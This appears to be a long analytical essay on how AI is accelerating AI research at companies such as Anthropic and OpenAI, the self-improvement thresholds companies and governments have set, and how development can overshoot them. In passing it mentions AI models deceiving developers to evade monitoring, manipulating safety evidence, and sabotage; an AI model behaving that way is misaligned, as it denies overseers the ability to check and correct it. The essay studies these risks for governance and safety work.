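With 24-week rounds, the company loses almost nothing to a rival that skips the review. With two-week rounds, the rival is more than three times as far ahead after one year. The review now takes up half of every round, even though the reviewers are no slower, so managers under competitive pressure have a strong reason to cut it.

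The company could review only every twelfth system. The added time would fall back to 8%, but AI would improve about threefold between reviews and might pass a dangerous level without anyone noticing. Or people could review each system while the next round goes ahead. That adds no time unless they find a serious flaw, in which case the flawed system has already built its successor.

AI could also do some of the reviewing. Li and colleagues model a company that gives a fixed share of its AI labour to oversight research and the rest to making AI more capable. In their model, whether oversight keeps up in the long run depends on how much oversight research speeds up with extra labour and how quickly its problems get harder. Nobody has measured either. The size of the share determines the long-run outcome only in a borderline case, but a larger share can still delay the point at which oversight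 falls behind. They caution against reading their result as showing that fixed safety spending is useless.

A compulsory review of fixed length would set a minimum generation time. If every system had to pass a two-week review before doing any research, no round could take less than two weeks, and by Ord's theorem ability couldn't reach infinity on a finite date. But the rule would limit only the number of rounds, so a company could save up its improvements and make each new system a much bigger jump. Reviewers would then have a harder job and the same two weeks to do it. Ord also mentions a possible limit on how much ability may rise per month. This would cover large jumps as well as frequent ones, provided that regulators could measure ability well enough to enforce it.

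## How close are AI companies to this point now?

Regulators couldn't yet enforce such a limit with confidence, because even the AI companies are unsure how fast their systems are improving and how much of the improvement comes from AI. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as in 2024, while outside researchers estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures can be right, because a company can write far more code without making proportionally more progress.

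Whether AI does most of the work still depends on how you measure it. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic. The company's progress might now slow by about 40% without AI, but it would probably still come close to a halt without the people.

### How much of the work AI does

AI wrote a few percent of the code added to Anthropic's main codebase before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. By May 2026 the share was over 80%. The true figure may be higher, because Anthropic can't trace everything Claude writes, and some of the remaining code comes from other automated tools. Code output per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as Claude learned to work alone for longer.

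Some of this is work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. This does not mean Claude saved four years of labour, because Anthropic probably would not have paid anyone to spend that long on those errors.

A better measure is the share of all research and development work that Claude completes with only high-level supervision. At Anthropic, this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. AI may also have done much of the remaining 74% under closer supervision. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end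 of that year. A few months of rapid growth is weak evidence for this forecast. The tasks AI learns last will probably be the hardest, so the share could level off well before 100%.

Claude is also getting better at vague assignments. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, its success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May. But another copy of Claude judged which sessions had succeeded, and the rate can also change if people give Claude different work.

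OpenAI has published data on how much AI its researchers use. According to dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, one of the company's graphs shows that a researcher who used more AI than 90% of colleagues was using about $7,500 worth a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. That would come to nearly $2 million over 250 working days. Even if the real cost to OpenAI is a tenth of the list price, as dprkay supposes, spending could double only a few more times before it became unaffordable. Spending also doesn't measure results, since a researcher could spend $7,500 a day on agents that test bad ideas.

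### From more code to more progress

Coding takes up only part of a researcher's time, so eight times as much code doesn't make a researcher eight times as productive. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used standard economic models to estimate the productivity gain. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. In the simplest model, a researcher's output is the square root of the amount of code times the square root of the amount of other work. If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

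This result hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other work. If it substitutes poorly, extra code adds little, so researchers would write eight times as much only if AI made coding about 23 times as fast. Coding would then take about a sixth of their time, leaving more for other work, so their output would still rise to about 2.7 times its earlier level. If code substitutes well, researchers would write eight times as much once coding was only about five times as fast, and their output would rise to about 2.9 times its earlier level.

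It matters more whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate is 1.8. If Claude's code is padded by that factor, Anthropic's eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and researchers get only 2.1 times as much done.

Other people at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush suggests that AI might write 1.5 times as many lines for the same purpose and that about half the code might have very little value. This would leave about 2.7 times as much useful code and a productivity gain of only 1.6 times. Kwa replies that extra lines can't explain most of the recent growth, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, and code per person has since risen from 2.5 times the old level to 8 times in mid-2026. This is a good reply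 about the extra lines, but it doesn't rule out that much of the new code works but isn't needed much. Kwa's best guess is a productivity gain of about 2.5 times.

When researchers get more done, progress speeds up by a smaller factor, because experiments also need chips. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that the pace of research rises with labour to the power 0.55, with compute accounting for the rest. By this rule, the eightfold increase in code could mean that research is 1.8 times as fast, based on a 2.8-fold gain in labour, or 1.3 times as fast, based on Rush's 1.6-fold gain.

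People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are even less reliable. METR's 2025 experiment randomly assigned tasks to be done with or without AI. Developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR (2026) thinks AI probably helps developers more now, but its newer data are weak evidence of how much. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

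In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI raised the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic thought the fourfold gain its staff reported in March was somewhat too high.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models improve. The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks from August to October studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice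 as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

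The interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is. As Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fit the data about equally well, give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic's progress had also been fairly slow for a while before late 2025, which may make the later increase look larger.

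When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the rise since then and mean that the true speed-up is smaller than 1.9. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

It is also hard to tell a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Claude Mythos Preview scored so well that the public models' results alone could be explained by Anthropic making one big advance and then continuing at its old speed. METR also had scores for unreleased models, which make this explanation less plausible. According to Mowshowitz, adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. dprkay redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper line afterwards, and found that progress after the jump was still 1.6 to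 1.7 times as fast as before. dprkay thinks the pace was probably about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and only recently reached twice the old one.

Index scores are also only loosely related to how well models do difficult research. They come mostly from tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on a growing number of the benchmarks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) describes the same problem with public models, whose abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

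METR says its judgement rests on more than the index, but outsiders can't check the other evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help competitors move faster. METR also never asked to use the unreleased models itself, and worked from records and interviews instead.

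METR has some independence. It runs on donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

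Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In April, Anthropic said the effect of AI was "well short of" doubling its overall progress. In a public report in August, it said AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. METR also read a confidential version of that report, which put the central estimate just below 2, and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The two estimates did not come from separate data, so their agreement is less reassuring.

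### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause Anthropic's acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, but the company's staff had no consensus. Anthropic removed some of the evidence, including the reasons for METR's guess.

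If progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one, so losing AI would cut progress by 40%. Lifland and colleagues based their multiplier of 1.7 on the same two figures. If AI's share of the increase stays at 80%, losing AI would cut progress by 18% at a total speed-up of 1.3 and by 53% at a speed-up of 3. The point where losing AI would halve progress is therefore within METR's range, but Anthropic has probably not reached it.

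The 80% could be much too high. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. It trained these by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from its successes. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused the change. Anthropic's models showed no such speed-up until late 2025, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. If AI agents were speeding up research everywhere, one might also expect OpenAI's progress to have sped up a second time.

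This explanation fits the timing well, and METR partly agrees with it about late 2025. But OpenAI may since have had its second speed-up. The company published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). This loss measures how badly its models predict text they haven't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated from these data that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would suggest that the decline should slow instead.

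Late adoption of reasoning training can't easily explain that, because pretraining happens first. But the data don't show that AI caused the change. Researchers may have found a better method themselves, and nobody knows how large a gain in research ability a given fall in loss represents. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

A doubling of progress would also mean that AI makes individual researchers much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's estimate. Suppose better software and more training compute each contribute one unit of progress a month. To double the total from two to four while compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three.

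Cotra allows for software progress being two to three times as fast. Software research needs both labour and experiments, and if both matter equally, tripling its pace with the same compute takes nine times the labour. A company that moves faster also uses up its easy ideas faster. Cotra arrives at about a tenfold increase in labour, equivalent to each researcher doing ten days' work in one. Under Greenblatt's rule, doubling the pace of research takes only about 3.5 times the labour.

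In informal emoji polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treats this as very loose evidence, and Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain, so the similarity between the two figures may be a coincidence. Cotra's calculation still explains how people could feel ten times as productive at a company whose models are improving only twice as fast.

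*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) argues that extra labour from AI has already sped up progress about twofold without running into a limit from scarce compute, although that limit could still appear later. If the pace really did double, compute is a less strict limit than some economists have thought. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

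Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than it seemed before. If AI did not cause the speed-up, progress must have become easier for some other reason, which suggests that the last link is stronger. Davidson now expects full automation considerably sooner, but is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow. Cunningham and colleagues' September estimate that the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs may therefore be too low.

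### Whether AI could continue without people

Much of the work that humans still do is deciding what to try. Anthropic tested how well models do this, using real sessions in which researchers and Claude investigated problems such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

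Cunningham and colleagues cite this 64% as evidence of improving judgement, but it is less impressive than it sounds because Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher was known to have made a poor choice. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. At these rates, the model's choice would usually be better than the researcher's only if researchers chose poorly at more than two-thirds of such moments. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence of progress, because both models faced the same situations.

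Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) made a fairer comparison in *TasteVal*. Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions for eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a separate coding agent, the same one throughout, ran the experiments. They compared it with the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute, so it needed less than half as much for the same result. Models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

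If this held across AI research, it would weaken the argument that a lack of chips will limit AI progress, because researchers would learn more from each chip. But eight tasks are a small sample, and someone else had chosen them. The recruited experts may also be less skilled than the best people at a leading company.

Salvaggio's sceptical case relies on a much less favourable result from the study in which agents did the engineering well but the research badly. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 after that study, so newer models may do better. But the study also covered more of a researcher's job than planning efficient experiments for a given task, including recognising when to drop a failed approach.

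A safety study that Anthropic published in April 2026 is the closest thing to a test of AI research without people. The research problem was how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. The score is the share of the gap that a method closes between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the weak model scores 60 and the strong model trained on correct answers scores 80, closing 23% of the gap gives a score of 64.6, and closing 97% gives 79.4.

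Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, ran the experiments and shared their findings, closed 97%. The agents spent 800 hours, about ten times what two people work in a week, so the two groups didn't put in equal effort. But the agents used only about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour, and a company could afford to run many such projects at that price.

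The result also has a serious weakness because it didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Part of what the agents found worked in their small experiment but not where it would be useful. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, so the agents didn't have to do two of the hardest parts of research, finding a question worth asking and deciding what would count as an answer.

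According to METR, AI at Anthropic can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life" that suggest it may soon. The company is therefore far from meeting Cotra's 25% definition of full automation. Cotra's guess that present-day agents would soon get stuck on their own is still plausible, but no company has tested it. Anthropic could partly test it by giving one small research team's projects entirely to agents for three months, including the choice of what to study, and seeing how many of the results worked in its next full-size model.

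## Which thresholds have companies and governments set?

Under its safety policy, Anthropic decides whether its AI has crossed a threshold in AI research by judging what its models could do and how fast they are improving, and it doesn't have to run that experiment. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written their own thresholds, and they also judge for themselves whether their models have crossed them. Laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice cover safety plans and incident reports, but none of them sets a level of self-improvement at which a company has to stop.

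### Anthropic's two tests

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks. One of its thresholds covers AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. These fields include energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research, where it expects AI to be strong and progress to be easier to assess. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December.

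Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, AI that did their jobs for $4 billion would qualify. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. For this, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the normal rate. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

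Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as would normally take two. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times the training compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow about 81-fold. If training compute still triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to double the rate of progress.

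The choice of baseline could matter as much as the measurement. Anthropic compares the current rate with the fastest rate it has sustained for at least three generations of models without much help from AI. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company was fairly confident in August that its speed-up in 2025 came from causes other than AI. Suppose models had been gaining 10 points a year on some index and then gained 15 in 2025 without AI's help. The threshold would be 20 points a year measured from the old pace, or 30 if the faster pace lasted long enough to become the baseline.

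Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. They must then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must also approve the decision if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to risks that other companies are creating anyway.

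Crossing the threshold doesn't commit Anthropic to stopping. The company plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. Risk reports, with outside review, will describe progress on these plans.

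Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the industry as a whole. It says a developer past this threshold should make a strong argument that even its chief executive couldn't misuse the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models have no dangerous goals. The developer should also allow for the possibility that AI has manipulated the evidence, because AI might by then be doing much of the safety research. But Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

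Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) went further, committing the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic says it changed this because the least careful companies would set the pace if one careful company paused alone. That is a serious argument about total risk, but crossing the threshold now has much weaker consequences.

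Anthropic still promises to delay development in one case: if it has or is about to have a model past the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In a close race, Anthropic is unlikely to have such evidence about its competitors.

### The 2026 filings

Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration in an amended prospectus filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 2 November 2026. The original prospectus, filed a week earlier, warned only that the company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

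*Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (凤凰网, 2026), in Chinese, gives the fullest account of the new passage. Anthropic based its warning on internal measurements and expectations for its next models, and said that no current model had crossed the threshold. It said it had no plans to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if this became technically possible. It was considering a policy change to keep people in control of development.

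Eight days later, Anthropic filed a second amendment, stating that it had now "made a determination that we have met this threshold", again because of expected models and its overall rate of progress. In its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, the company concluded that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the safety document covers a single model, while the amendment covers the direction of the company's research.

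That difference may affect what Anthropic has to do next. The policy requires a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If only the company's pace has crossed it, a literal reader could argue that no model triggers the review yet. Anthropic would have trouble defending that reading, since outside review is also part of its general plan for this threshold. Anthropic says it is still evaluating the implications. Its last risk report came out in August, and the policy calls for one every three to six months, so the next is due by February 2027.

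Outsiders can't check the determination. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and METR had to leave the company's forecasts for future models out of its own assessment. A prospectus is also an awkward source, because companies describe risks to investors partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a warning that a product may soon improve itself is good advertising. But Anthropic's announcement doesn't look far-fetched. Cotra had already argued on 6 November that the company was past the threshold, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the July models were past it.

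On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The policy does not list such a pause among the steps for this threshold.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, sets two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's leadership makes the decisions, with advice from an internal safety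 group.

OpenAI requires stronger security for models that reach its High threshold. At Critical, it would halt development until it had worked out what safeguards such a model needs. This is the strictest consequence that any of the three companies attaches to self-improvement, though OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

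The evidence on whether the Critical threshold has been reached is mixed. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days, so it is hardly a superhuman research scientist. But the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss looks faster than the fivefold pace in the definition, though a fall in loss is hard to convert into generations of models.

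The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, also has two levels. The lower level applies when a model has already helped speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. The higher level applies when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at roughly the same total cost. Both levels call for stronger security and a review of the safety case before release, and the company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use.

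| Threshold | What the company measures | Who decides | What follows | Nearest of the four thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, substitution | Whether models could replace all research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | More monitoring, security and testing, with outside review | Level of ability |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Whether progress is, or will be, twice as fast, plausibly because of AI | The same | The same | Progress feeds on itself |
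| OpenAI, High | How much a model helps each researcher | Leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Stronger security | Level of ability |
| OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research, or progress five times as fast for several months | The same | Development halts until safeguards exist | Level of ability, or progress feeds on itself |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Whether AI has substantially sped up progress | Internal governance bodies | Stronger security and safety reviews | Progress feeds on itself |
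| Google DeepMind, automation | Whether a model can replace any team improving algorithms | The same | The same, with stricter security | Level of ability |

The matches in the last column are loose, especially for speed, because progress can double once and then stay at the new pace without causing further acceleration. Anthropic guards against counting such cases by requiring signs of further acceleration, and OpenAI by requiring the speed-up to last for months. The speed-ups they require also differ greatly in size. If AI let a company improve its models three times as fast as before, it would be well past Anthropic's threshold but short of OpenAI's Critical level.

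None of the six marks the point where AI supplies most of the improvement. Anthropic can meet its acceleration test while AI contributes well under half of total progress, because AI only has to cause a substantial part of the acceleration. None marks the point where people can no longer understand or stop what happens, either. Anthropic's separate threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage with irreversible effects comes closer, but it concerns what the AI might do. A company could lose its understanding of its own research even if the AI never tried to deceive anyone.

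### What the law requires inside companies

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, known as SB 53, covers AI that a company uses only internally. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Developers must report some incidents that happen inside the company, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

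But each company chooses its own thresholds, and the law doesn't require figures on how much research AI does or how fast research is progressing. It defines a catastrophe by the damage from a single incident, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in losses. A tenfold speed-up in a company's research within a month would not itself be an incident if nobody got hurt.

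New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The shorter deadline helps when something goes wrong, but it doesn't give the state any information about how far automation has gone when there are no incidents to report.

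The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to assess the risk of losing control of their most capable models, and to consider whether a model can improve itself or automate AI research. But many duties under the Act begin when a company puts a model on the European market. The Act's preamble excludes models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. A company might therefore argue that an unreleased research model falls outside the rules, even if that model built the next one the company sold.

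This gap could become large. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. Many pointed out that selling access would help competitors and take up chips that the company could use for its own research.

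Chan and colleagues conclude that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what companies should measure. They also suggest that independent evaluators could test a system before a company uses it internally, or that auditors could work inside the company, as inspectors from the US nuclear regulator do at power plants. Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest rules mainly to companies whose AI is among the most capable at research or exceeds a set level of research ability.

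### Proposed bans

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill in the US Congress in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*, published in the magazine Reason in November, objects that the bill would outlaw AI that already exists.

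That month, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban could take effect earlier in a takeoff than a ban on superintelligence, because it would regulate a way of doing research rather than the result. But recursive self-improvement in the broad sense already includes much ordinary work at AI companies, so a ban would have to specify how much of the work AI may do, or which parts.

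Jackson directs AI security research at the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit organisation. In the institute's paper *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Configurations matter because the same model can be fairly safe in one and risky in another.

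Suppose a model at one company suggests changes to training code, and an engineer reads each change and tries it in a small experiment. At another company, the same model makes the changes itself, trains its successor with them and has the successor do the next round, while people see only a weekly summary. The model's test scores are the same at both companies, so a rule based on ability would treat them alike. A rule based on configurations could exempt the first company and require strict safeguards at the second. But a company can change its configuration in an afternoon, so a regulator would need regular access to know which one was in use.

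### Whether a written line can track the risk

Many researchers doubt that any such threshold can work. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were in academia, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at non-profits. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews.

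People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Several interviewees attributed the difference to culture. Company researchers had watched earlier objections fail, and academics work in a field with a long history of broken promises. Company researchers may also have joined because they already believed in the idea, and their employers need to impress investors.

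These counts are a poor guide to what people in the field think. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some of them through personal contacts. One researcher devised the categories for the analysis, and Claude sorted the interviews for some of the charts. The interviews also predate the acceleration of 2026. They are mainly useful for the arguments the interviewees made.

Participants were split on "red lines", which the study defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. A forecaster raised the deepest objection: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion. A score of 90% on a coding test is easy to check, but a model could reach it and still be very bad at choosing research projects. "Autonomous self-improvement" is much closer to the risk, but nobody knows exactly how to measure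 it, and a broad definition might include software that only optimises other software.

Anthropic's threshold concerns the pace of progress due to AI, which is close to what people fear but hard to measure. METR's estimates of that pace ranged from below the threshold to well above it. Anthropic could instead have set the threshold at AI completing half of the company's research with only high-level supervision. That would be easier to check, but AI might reach it by doing thousands of easy tasks.

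Other participants doubted that anyone could enforce a line without intrusive surveillance, or thought it would come either too late to have any effect or so early that it might block useful work and look silly in hindsight. Five clearly preferred transparency, such as requiring companies to report how much of their AI research they have automated.

One former company researcher described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". This suggests the best reply to the sceptics, which is that a rough line settles in advance when people have to act and lets outsiders see whether they did. People who wait for a perfect measure can always find a reason to wait longer. Anthropic's threshold is vague and experts disagree about when the company crossed it, but it still gave the company something definite to disclose to investors and METR something definite to dispute.

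The reply works better when crossing a threshold triggers a mild response. Suppose a threshold gives a false alarm half the time. If crossing it triggers a two-week outside review, a company can tolerate the false alarms. If it triggers a year-long halt, the company will dispute every measurement, and it will often be right. A rough threshold is therefore good enough for reporting and review, but a halt needs better evidence. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder requirements, but version 3.4 doesn't include any for AI research.

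## How can AI development overshoot a threshold?

AI development overshoots a threshold when it passes a level of ability at which developers meant to stop, test or add safeguards, before they notice or can act. This can happen because nothing marks the level, because ability keeps rising while people test and decide, or because a small advance lets a company put a large stock of existing resources to a new use. A company that waits for proof that a model is dangerous may have been using that model for months by the time the proof arrives. Mild requirements make it more practical to set a threshold early, before there is proof.

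### Passing human level

AI might not stay at human level for long. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares AI to a train that might not even slow down at "Humanville Station". Human level is the level of ability that one species happened to evolve, and no step in training a model refers to it. More compute or better training will usually produce a better model, whether the old one was slightly below human level or slightly above it.

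Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that people also misjudge the distances between levels of intelligence. The village idiot and Einstein, whom we think of as opposite extremes, are close together on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. AI could take decades to get from mouse to village idiot and then pass Einstein soon afterwards, without any change in its rate of progress.

AI progress might pause near human level because language models learn first from human writing, and imitating people may not be enough to surpass them. Training on problems whose answers a computer can check gets around this limit, so a pause is more likely in fields without such problems. Because AI would pass human level in some fields before others, a company that planned to stop at human level would have no single moment to stop.

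Yudkowsky and Nate Soares add an argument from evolution in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's but is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew in small steps, and eventually our species could go to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI might likewise cross some critical threshold through ordinary improvements.

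This is a single case, and much of what people have achieved depends on language and accumulated knowledge, which AI systems had from the start. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this and say that nobody knows where the thresholds for AI are or how close AI is to them. But a company can't plan to stop just short of a threshold if nobody knows where it is.

### The cost of delay

Even if people know where a threshold is, they need time to respond. Suppose ability doubles every *D* months, and people take *L* months to notice that a model has passed the threshold and to act. By then, ability exceeds the threshold by a factor of

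2^(*L*/*D*)

With a delay of three months, that is about 1.7 if ability doubles every four months, and 8 if it doubles every month.

| Doubling time | 1-month delay | 3-month delay | 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 months | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 2.8 | 8 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 64 |

How far AI development overshoots a threshold depends only on the ratio of the developer's response delay to the time AI ability takes to double. A company that takes three months to respond when ability doubles every month overshoots as far as one that takes a year when ability doubles every four months.

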